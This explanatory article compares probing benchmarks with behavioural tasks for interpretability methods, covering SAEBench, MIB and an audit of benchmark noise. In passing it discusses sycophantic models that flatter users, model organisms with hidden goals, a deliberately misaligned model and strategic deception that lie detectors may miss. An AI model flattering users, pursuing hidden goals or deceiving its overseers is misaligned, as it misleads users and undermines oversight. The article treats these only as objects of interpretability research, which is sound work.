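# Evaluating interpretability methods: behavioural tasks versus probing benchmarks

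## What does it mean to evaluate an interpretability method?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, through their internals as well as their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued the information that networks hold, mostly by training small classifiers on their internal states. By mid-2024 others could extract separate features from models with billions of parameters, and more recent methods describe a model's internal state in plain English.

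Researchers have two broad ways to check whether a new interpretability method improves on earlier ones. They can score what the method produces from the network's internals, for example by measuring how well its features sort labelled text, or they can test whether the method helps someone find, predict or change what the model does. A method may do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other, so the choice of test affects which methods people go on to build.

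### The tools

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An interpretability method uses a model's internals, usually its activations, to make claims about the model or find ways to change it.

Suppose a user gives a model an anecdote about a quarrel between friends, adds "I think the author is in the wrong", and asks for its view. The model agrees, but it reaches the opposite verdict when the user leaves the opinion out. Researchers call this tendency to flatter the user sycophancy. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a test around similar cases in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum. Different interpretability tools would give a researcher quite different information about this behaviour.

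A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. To detect sycophancy, they would collect activations from flattering and frank replies and fit weights that separate the two groups. Given the activations from a flattering reply, the probe outputs a single estimated probability of flattery, such as 0.9. Researchers would need to train a separate probe to detect a different trait.

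A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, which nobody chooses beforehand. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation x into a list z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), at least as long as x and with most entries at zero, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. A decoder then approximates the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training reduces the gap between x and x̂ while keeping z sparse. For the flattering reply, the output is a list of active features and their strengths. A researcher still has to study the texts that activate each feature to guess what it tracks, such as agreement with the user or quarrels. SAEs come in several competing designs, or architectures, such as BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

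Steering changes the model instead of describing it. It starts with a direction v in activation space that corresponds to a trait. As *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) explains, projecting an activation onto v measures the trait, and adding βv to the activation while the model writes alters it. A positive β strengthens the trait, a negative β weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. If steering against flattery works, the model's new reply returns to the verdict it gave before the user stated an opinion. The direction need not come from examples of flattery. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reuses directions for general roles, which were not extracted with sycophancy in mind, and reports that steering with them rivals steering that targets sycophancy.

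An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher could give it the activations from the flattering reply, ask "Is the model agreeing in order to please the user?", and get an answer in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a model trained to give hints for the word "tree" without writing it. The oracle produced the word from that model's activations.

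A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns that text back into an activation. For the flattering reply, the text might mention that the user has already taken a side and that the answer is likely to agree with them.

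### Why nobody can simply look up the answer

Any of these outputs could be wrong. A company can test a spam filter on emails that people have sorted by hand. The equivalent test for an interpretability method would need a list of the concepts the language model really uses and the activations that carry them, but no such list exists. Chanin notes that the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so nobody can measure directly how many of them an SAE has found. Methods that produce English have the same problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that its researchers cannot directly check an explanation because they do not know what the activation encodes.

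One way round the problem is to build something whose internals are known from the start. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to carry out algorithms they had specified. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) moved further from real models and generated artificial activations from features they had defined. Both approaches let researchers check a method's results against exact correct answers, but only for artificial objects. SynthSAEBench reproduces several known weaknesses of SAEs trained on language models, which is some reassurance that its results carry over to real models.

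On real models, a method can score highly for the wrong reason. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated different types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but they did so by detecting the format of the questions. Their accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed information about the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response from the activations.

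Even a sound probe tests only whether information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes. A probe could therefore detect the user's opinion in a model's activations even if that opinion never affected the model's verdict.

Activation oracles are even harder to check because they are capable models themselves. The post that introduced them on Anthropic's alignment site gives the example of a model that has registered several facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw that conclusion itself, and a researcher would then wrongly attribute it to the model under study. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from an activation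 and answers from that text alone. In the running example, an oracle that recovers the words "I think the author is in the wrong" can guess at flattery as well as anyone who reads the conversation, so its correct answer would reveal nothing further about the model.

### Probing measures and behavioural tasks

Nobody has the ideal answer key, so every test needs another source of right answers, and the two kinds of test differ in that source. A probing measure scores how well a method's internal products, such as features or reconstructions, match labels, concepts or the original activations. A behavioural task scores a method against facts about what the model does, will do, or does after a change.

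The names can mislead, because both kinds of test can use probes. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to intervene in a situation, trained probes on the same activations with the same recipe but different labels. Some probes predicted the model's own final decision, which is a behavioural task. Others predicted the correct type of intervention out of five, regardless of what the model went on to do, which is a probing measure. This second group scored 0.506 before the model began to reason and only 0.335 by the end, against a floor of about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The researchers needed both sets of labels to conclude that the model registers the kind of situation at once and uses its reasoning to turn that into a decision.

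A simple example is a probe that predicts whether a film review is positive. The right answer depends on the review and is the same whichever model read it, so the score is a probing measure. This is still true if a researcher replaces the probe with an activation oracle and asks it whether the text expresses a positive sentiment, a question Karvonen and colleagues used in training.

Predicting whether a model is about to stop reasoning is a behavioural task. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Ivanova and colleagues cut these chains off partway and tested how well different methods could predict whether the model, Qwen3-32B, would finish thinking within the next 100 tokens. They compared several kinds of probe with a black-box baseline, which uses only the model's text and none of its internals. To label the test data, they ran the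 model 50 times from each cutoff point and kept only the cases where at least 45 runs agreed. These labels are specific to Qwen, because another model might keep reasoning from the same text. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) makes a similar comparison for predicting the model's eventual answer.

A sycophancy test can be a probing measure or a behavioural one, depending on what its labels describe. If annotators mark replies as fawning or frank and a probe learns to tell them apart, the label describes the wording, and the score is a probing measure. Ivanova and colleagues instead based their labels on the model's behaviour. For each anecdote, they ran the model 50 times with a neutral question and 50 times with the user's opinion added, then calculated how much the opinion raised the rate of agreement. They labelled an anecdote as producing sycophancy if the rise was more than 30 percentage points,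 and as not producing it if the rise was less than 5. Methods then had to predict from a single reply whether the model had agreed because of the user's opinion. This label doesn't depend on tone, so even a measured reply can count as sycophantic. The label is still disputable, because a model that is merely unsure will also shift towards the user's opinion. A baseline that used only the model's uncertainty scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and the researchers flag this as a shortcut.

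Reconstruction error belongs with the probing measures, since the right answer is the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A method that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a variant of this measure that is closer to a behavioural test. It replaces an activation with its reconstruction, lets the model continue, and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. This score depends on the model's output, but it measures only the general damage done by the substitution, not the effect on any particular behaviour, so it is reasonable to group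 it with reconstruction.

Changing a fact inside the model and then checking its answer mixes behavioural testing with probing. RAVEL, a test included in SAEBench, copies selected SAE feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should then say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages how well the intended change works and how well other facts are preserved. The test is behavioural in that the model's answers determine the score. But researchers decide what should change, using their own list of concepts, and the aim is to learn whether the SAE stores country and language separately. A good RAVEL score is evidence that features affect what the model writes, but much weaker evidence that the SAE would help someone discover a behaviour nobody had listed.

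### Two meanings of "proxy"

Researchers use the word "proxy" for both kinds of test, which causes confusion. Chanin's proxy metrics are scores, such as the accuracy of a probe on SAE features, that stand in for the unknown match between those features and the true ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends proxy tasks, which are almost the opposite. Its examples include predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, and uncovering the hidden goal of a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour so that they can check methods against it. These tasks stand in for the team's real goal, which usually concerns future models that nobody can study yet. Ivanova and colleagues use the word in this second sense.

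"Probing measure" and "behavioural task" avoid the clash, although they do not exactly match the older terms. Chanin, for example, counts RAVEL as a proxy metric. A probing benchmark is a standard set of probing measures for ranking methods. A panel is a set of different behavioural tasks on which every method receives a score. Transfer is how closely better scores on one measure go with better scores on another.

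### What a score is for

A score can also play different roles in a project, and people who disagree about a measure often disagree about which role it should play. It can be a training objective, which an algorithm optimizes automatically. It can guide development by helping researchers choose between versions of a method. It can also be a final test, used only after those choices are fixed.

The work on NLAs used different measures for training, monitoring progress and final testing. The training objective was reconstruction error, which doesn't reward text for being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tracked how informative the explanations were during training, for instance whether they revealed a user's occupation when the context implied it, and found that informativeness increased. For the final test, they asked an automated auditor to use the NLA to find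 the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model.

Work on SAEs has often been less careful to separate these roles. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues complain that most proposals for better SAEs only checked whether reconstruction improved at a given sparsity, so part of the training objective was also the measure of progress. Google DeepMind's team came to regret relying on the same trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in its 2024 SAE research. The team could not tell what a lower but still substantial error implied about how an SAE could be used.

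Behavioural tasks can also be misused. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could top a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. One safeguard is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses a different kind of data from that used for training or tuning. Ivanova and colleagues, for example, tuned methods for detecting sycophancy on moral anecdotes and then tested them on judgements about sarcasm. Researchers disagree about whether behavioural tasks should guide development or be kept for the final test. If a team uses a task to choose its method, it needs a new one for the final test.

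## How does a probing benchmark turn activations into a score?

Much of the work on probing benchmarks concerns SAEs, partly because SAE training already yields two numbers that are easy to compare.

### Error and sparsity

The original SAE design uses the encoder and decoder given earlier, with σ as a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b so that the features z and the reconstruction x̂ minimise a loss with two parts:

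L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second part adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Later architectures change some part of this method. TopK, for example, enforces sparsity directly by keeping only the k strongest features for each activation.

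Researchers measure sparsity as L0, the average number of features that are active at once. For error they use either the squared difference above or a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the language model's normal next-token loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. If the three losses were 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the SAE would recover (2.8 − 10) / (2.5 − 10) = 0.96 of the lost performance.

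An SAE can have low reconstruction error at a given L0, the usual standard in early papers, and still explain nothing about the model. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, which could assign a separate feature to every activation and so achieve perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1. They built SAEBench to measure other qualities. It keeps loss recovered and adds seven more scores, all computed on a trained SAE without changing its weights.

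### Scores that read the features

K-sparse probing, the simplest of the seven, tests whether a few SAE features are enough to recognise a concept. It averages each feature over the tokens of a text, picks the k features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a logistic regression on those features alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts.

A made-up example has ten film reviews and an SAE with only three features. Feature A responds to praise, B to complaints and C to plot descriptions.

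| Review | Label | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | positive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Training 2 | positive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Training 3 | positive | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Training 4 | negative | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Training 5 | negative | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Training 6 | negative | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Test 1 | positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Test 2 | positive | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Test 3 | negative | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
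| Test 4 | negative | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Over the training reviews, A averages 0.5 for positive reviews and 0.1 for negative ones, a difference of 0.4. The difference is 0.3 for B and zero for C, so with k = 1 the procedure picks A. A logistic regression on one feature amounts to a cut-off, which would fall at about 0.25 here. This cut-off classifies three of the four test reviews correctly but misses Test 2, a positive review with little open praise, so the score is 0.75. With k = 2, the probe also receives B and can learn a rule such as "positive if A exceeds B". That rule classifies all six training reviews and all four test reviews correctly, so the score rises to 1.

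The choice of k determines what kind of SAE scores well. An SAE that split praise into one feature for acting and another for plot might hold as much information, but it would probably score lower at k = 1. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1 because a single feature per concept is easiest for people to read. Their version has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts.

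The absorption score measures a fault that training an SAE for sparsity can cause. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one feature for pigs and one for mammals would activate both on the word "pig". It can learn features for "pig" and "mammal other than pig" instead, so that only one activates. The second feature then looks like a mammal detector but doesn't activate on "pig".

SAEBench tests for such holes with spelling, where correct labels cost nothing. For each letter, the researchers train an ordinary probe on the model's activations to find the direction that marks, say, words starting with S. They use k-sparse probing to find the SAE's main features for that letter. For each word, they then compare how much the main features and any other features contribute to the S direction:

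absorption = contribution of other features / (contribution of other features + contribution of main features)

If the main features contributed 0.2 and the others 0.6, absorption for that word would be 0.75. If the main features account for everything in the activation, absorption is zero. SAEBench averages absorption over the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly and reports one minus that average, so a higher score is better.

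Automated interpretation uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, instead of a probe. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then receives 14 unlabelled passages, four chosen because they activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the accuracy of those predictions over 1,000 features. Most features don't activate on most text, so a model that always answered "none" would be right about roughly ten of the 14 passages, an accuracy of about 0.71. A score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

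### Scores that remove or change features

The remaining four scores intervene on the features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned something it shouldn't have. In one version, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier picks up on gender as well as profession. They train a second probe to predict gender, find the SAE features that contribute most to it, and set them to zero. Then they test the first classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

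SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the probe's accuracy before the removal, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of another probe trained directly on profession. If these were 0.60, 0.81 and 0.95, the SCR score would be (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.6. A high score requires the SAE to represent gender in a few features that carry little information about profession. The main results come from removing 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

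Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no biased data. The researchers train a separate probe for each of five professions, including accountant and dentist, and find the SAE features that matter most to each probe. They set one profession's features to zero at a time and measure the accuracy of all five probes. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the targeted profession minus the average fall for the others. If every probe started at 0.95 accuracy, and removing the accountant features cut the accountant probe's accuracy to 0.70 and the others' to 0.93, that removal would contribute 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 to the score, before averaging.

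SCR and TPP are fast because they reuse saved activations instead of running the language model again. TPP takes about two minutes per SAE on one graphics card. RAVEL, which tries to make the model place Paris in Japan, takes 45 minutes because the model has to generate new answers after every change. SAEBench trains a mask on 7,000 examples to select which features to copy from one city or Nobel laureate to another, then tests it on 3,000 more. A supervised method that learns its own directions for each attribute reached 0.87, which is a practical ceiling for the SAE scores.

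The unlearning score also depends on what the model writes. The researchers look for features that activate often on texts about hazardous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles. Whenever one of these features activates, they set it to a large negative value. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects such as geography. The researchers try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discard any that push accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%, and base the score on the lowest remaining accuracy on the biology questions. They include only questions that the unmodified model gets right in every ordering of the answers, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from questions it had only guessed correctly.

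### Which architectures did best

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs from seven architectures on two language models, using the same data in the same order. Their main comparison uses SAEs with about 65,000 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One of the architectures, Matryoshka, learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy. At the usual sparsity levels, it came first on five of the eight scores: k-sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

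Matryoshka SAEs separated concepts best but ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered when fewer than 100 features were active. The order, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. A researcher who chose an architecture by reconstruction, the older standard, would therefore have passed over Matryoshka. Gated SAEs likewise reconstructed activations better than p-annealing SAEs but showed more absorption. The original ReLU design came last on reconstruction and trailed on several other scores, but it had the best single-feature probing result once more than 200 features were active.

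Making an SAE larger produced a similar split. As the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, every architecture improved on loss recovered and automated interpretation. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs break concepts into finer pieces, so removing 20 features no longer removes the whole concept. Matryoshka's broad features would protect it from this. The explanation fits the results, but the comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the architectures as the cause.

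Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappeared in the smaller of the two language models, Pythia-160M. The researchers attribute this to the model representing concepts such as professions poorly, which leaves even a good SAE with little to separate. SAEs with more than 400 active features scored better on RAVEL and TPP, although earlier work had found the most readable features in SAEs with 20 to 200. No level of sparsity was best on every score, and the researchers advise against merging the eight scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary.

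As a check, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights. That model has learned nothing, so a useful metric should score its SAEs much lower than a trained model's. k-sparse probing and SCR did, but automated interpretation scored the trained model's SAEs only slightly higher, and TPP scored them lower. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the TPP result, because probes on a random model start from a much lower accuracy. Small gaps between architectures also call for caution, since k-sparse probing scores fell in a narrow band. Chanin has since examined how reliable SAE benchmarks are.

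### Do SAE features make better probes?

Ranking SAEs against each other doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that methods without SAEs beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on that comparison. They reasoned that if SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built on those features should need less data and be harder to mislead than one built on raw activations.

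They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Using Gemma-2-9B, they selected SAE features by the difference in averages, as in the worked example, but usually kept 16 or 128 features and used only their activations at the last token. They trained the competing probes on the raw activations with five standard techniques: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

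The researchers chose probes using validation data, because picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have inflated the SAE scores. For each dataset, they recorded the test score of the ordinary probe that did best on validation data, then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, and it measures how much SAE probes add to the methods already available. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score when it does best on validation data by luck.

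Nobody expected SAEs to shine under such easy conditions, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. The harder conditions were meant to bring out their strengths:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** positive examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
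- **Shifted data:** on eight datasets, the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

The quiver test works only if the validation data resembles the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression for wrong labels and shifted data. On average, SAE probes did not improve performance under any of the four conditions, and they often did worse on shifted data.

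In one dataset, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. The AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it tracked the English words more than the idea. To check whether irrelevant features were misleading the probes, the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and dropped the least relevant. The gain was no more than about 0.05 on this task and one other, far less than the loss from the shift in test data.

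Several early successes for SAEs shrank once the researchers compared them with stronger baselines. When they pooled SAE features over all the tokens of a text, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes had no such access to earlier tokens. After the researchers gave them a learned way to combine tokens, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. Another apparent success was an SAE feature that separated human from AI-written text by responding to punctuation. It exposed a flaw in the dataset, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression revealed the same flaw when the researchers checked which tokens activated the classifier most.

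Newer SAEs did not clearly produce better probes either, despite years of work on reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs from the previous two years, using SAEs from the SAEBench team, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues were surprised to find that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent.

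There are reasonable objections to drawing a broad conclusion from this. In the thread under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, where lead researchers Subhash and Josh discuss their results, a commenter argues that even a perfect SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe, because the study used one layer for every task and a concept may have no simple form at that layer. An ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE probe can use only its few selected features. A respondent agrees that the fixed layer favours ordinary probes somewhat, but doubts that it made a big difference. The respondent also agrees that the results matter little to someone who uses SAEs only to discover features. Subhash and Josh think SAEs look most promising for that kind of exploration, since they found the dataset flaws much more easily with existing SAE tools.

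Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that recent evaluations mostly used clean labels and little distribution shift, and so may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested both noisy labels and shifted data, though they used only eight shifted datasets. Their result is strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect a concept that someone can already name and label, but much weaker evidence about whether they can find concepts that nobody has thought to label.

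### Locating what the model uses

A probe can succeed on information that the model does not use. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing activations and checking the model's output. MIB includes part of RAVEL, and both lie between probing and behavioural testing. Users tune their methods on public data and submit the results to a leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set.

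MIB has two tracks. The first concerns circuits, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task inside a model. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each sentence has a counterfactual partner, for example one in which the names trade places and the answer is "John". The test lets the proposed circuit process the original sentence and gives every other part of the model its activations from the partner. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still answer "Mary". The formula for this faithfulness is:

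f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the partner's answer. N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with nothing intact. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference, and 0 means it adds nothing.

A large circuit will usually be more faithful than a small one, so MIB tests each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. Writing C_k for the circuit that uses a fraction k of the connections, it computes two areas:

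CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components that hurt the model's performance can have a faithfulness of 1.3, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD. CMD is more useful to someone who wants to explain a model's mistakes, because those harmful components are part of the explanation.

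The best method overall estimated the importance of each connection from gradients, which takes far less computation than swapping connections one at a time. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 to 0.22 across models and tasks, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. The benchmark clearly distinguishes a working method from a useless one, though several leading methods had similar scores.

The second track, which includes SAEs, tests whether a method can find a particular variable in the activations. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carrying. The method must first identify which features store the carried digit. The test then runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47. If the method identified the right features, the model should leave out the carried one and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is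 the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Mueller and colleagues compared SAEs with four alternatives. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses supervision to learn directions in activation space for the variable. Three other methods start with existing features (single entries of the activation, principal components or SAE features) and train a mask to select the relevant ones. The crudest method copies the entire activation. The table gives scores averaged over layers for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the continent of a city, and the carried digit.

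| Method | Answer position (Gemma-2) | Continent (Gemma-2) | Carried digit (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Mask on single entries | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Mask on principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
| Mask on SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Entire activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

DAS had an advantage because it was the only method that learned its features from the variable it had to find. The comparison with single entries is stronger evidence against SAEs, because both methods used the same kind of supervised mask and the SAE features still did no better than the raw activations they were meant to clarify. In *AxBench*, Wu et al. (2025) also found that SAEs were not competitive, in tests that included steering.

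Low scores for the carried digit are harder to interpret. Every method scored poorly on it, and on Gemma-2 the results were no better than chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add numbers without carrying a one. MIB tests the hypothesis that the model uses a variable and the method for locating that variable at the same time, so a low score doesn't show which one was wrong.

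A later competition opened the benchmark to outside teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams. In the circuit task, one team averaged the importance scores from several existing methods and did best on CPR. Another team resampled the training data, discarded connections whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful, and did especially well on CMD. No method won on both measures, and many entries covered only some models and tasks.

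Only one team entered the track for variables. It extended DAS with nonlinear functions and raised the score for a city's continent on Llama-3.1 from 75 to about 84, with similar gains for country and language. It made no progress on the carried digit, where the simpler version of its method scored 53 and plain DAS scored 54. Arad and colleagues caution that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method can locate almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the method can learn to compute the variable on its own. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but they still call for more controls before anyone treats the higher scores as discoveries about the model.

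## Can probing benchmarks tell a better architecture from a worse one?

Researchers usually improve SAEs in small steps, such as a new sparsity penalty or activation function, and use SAEBench scores to decide whether each change helped. Others then build on whichever version scored higher. If the scores are mostly noise, researchers will adopt changes that do nothing and abandon some that work. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench's absorption test, audited the benchmark for this problem in May 2026. He found that it can distinguish very different SAEs but mostly fails to distinguish SAEs that differ only by the small changes researchers usually compare.

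He examined six scores: k-sparse probing, SCR, TPP, automated interpretation, RAVEL and sae-probes. Sae-probes, which was added to SAEBench after its publication, runs k-sparse probing on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, whereas the original k-sparse probing test takes all its tasks from five. He left out absorption, which tests for one fault, and unlearning, which needs a chat model.

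Chanin set five requirements for a good score. It should rise with an SAE's true quality where that quality is known, and it should rise as the SAE trains. Rerunning the evaluation with a different random seed should barely change it. Scores should differ between SAEs by much more than they fluctuate during training. The score should also rank SAEs in the same order under settings that ought to be interchangeable.

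No single collection of SAEs could test all five requirements, so he scored one SAE repeatedly, followed others through training, and compared scores with true quality on artificial data.

### Scoring one SAE five times

Some SAEBench evaluations involve random choices, such as which 1,000 features a language model has to describe. Chanin ran every evaluation five times, with different seeds, on a public SAE with about 65,000 features trained on Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores was noise.

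The spread determines how far apart two SAEs must score before the gap means anything. Suppose the noise in each score has standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent scores then has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², and so a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ were known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 1.96 × σ√2 only 5% of the time. But five runs give only an estimate, s. To allow for the error in s, Chanin replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the matching value of the t distribution with 5 − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom:

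smallest reliable difference = t × s × √2 = 2.776 × s × 1.414 ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes at k = 5, s was 0.002, so the smallest reliable difference is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008. The SAE averaged 0.800, so a rival that scored 0.805 might be no better. For TPP with 50 features removed, s was 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.083. The SAE averaged only 0.094 on that test, so a rival would have to score almost twice as high for one run of each to show that it was better.

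| Score | Average | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| k-sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
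| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The figure for k-sparse probing at k = 1 matters most for earlier results, because Karvonen and colleagues focused on that setting and the architectures they compared scored close together. Gaps of less than about 0.035 at k = 1 are weak evidence for ranking one architecture above another.

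Repeating the evaluation lowers the smallest reliable difference. With S runs per SAE, it becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t now has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. (Chanin gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than his formula implies.) Even with five runs per SAE, the smallest reliable difference for TPP with 50 features removed would be about 0.031, a third of the average score.

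These thresholds are rules of thumb. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more SAEs, trained on Gemma, GPT-2 and Llama models, and found a similar pattern. However, s for the same test could differ by a factor of about two between SAEs.

### Following SAEs through training

Training an SAE also introduces random variation. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts shared only about 30% of their features. Scoring one trained SAE repeatedly can't reveal this variation.

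He therefore trained two groups of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them at regular checkpoints. The varied group contained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with either 50 or 100 active features, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. The similar group contained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested sizes, from one to four, training sampled at each step. He trained each version from three random starts, for 300 million tokens.

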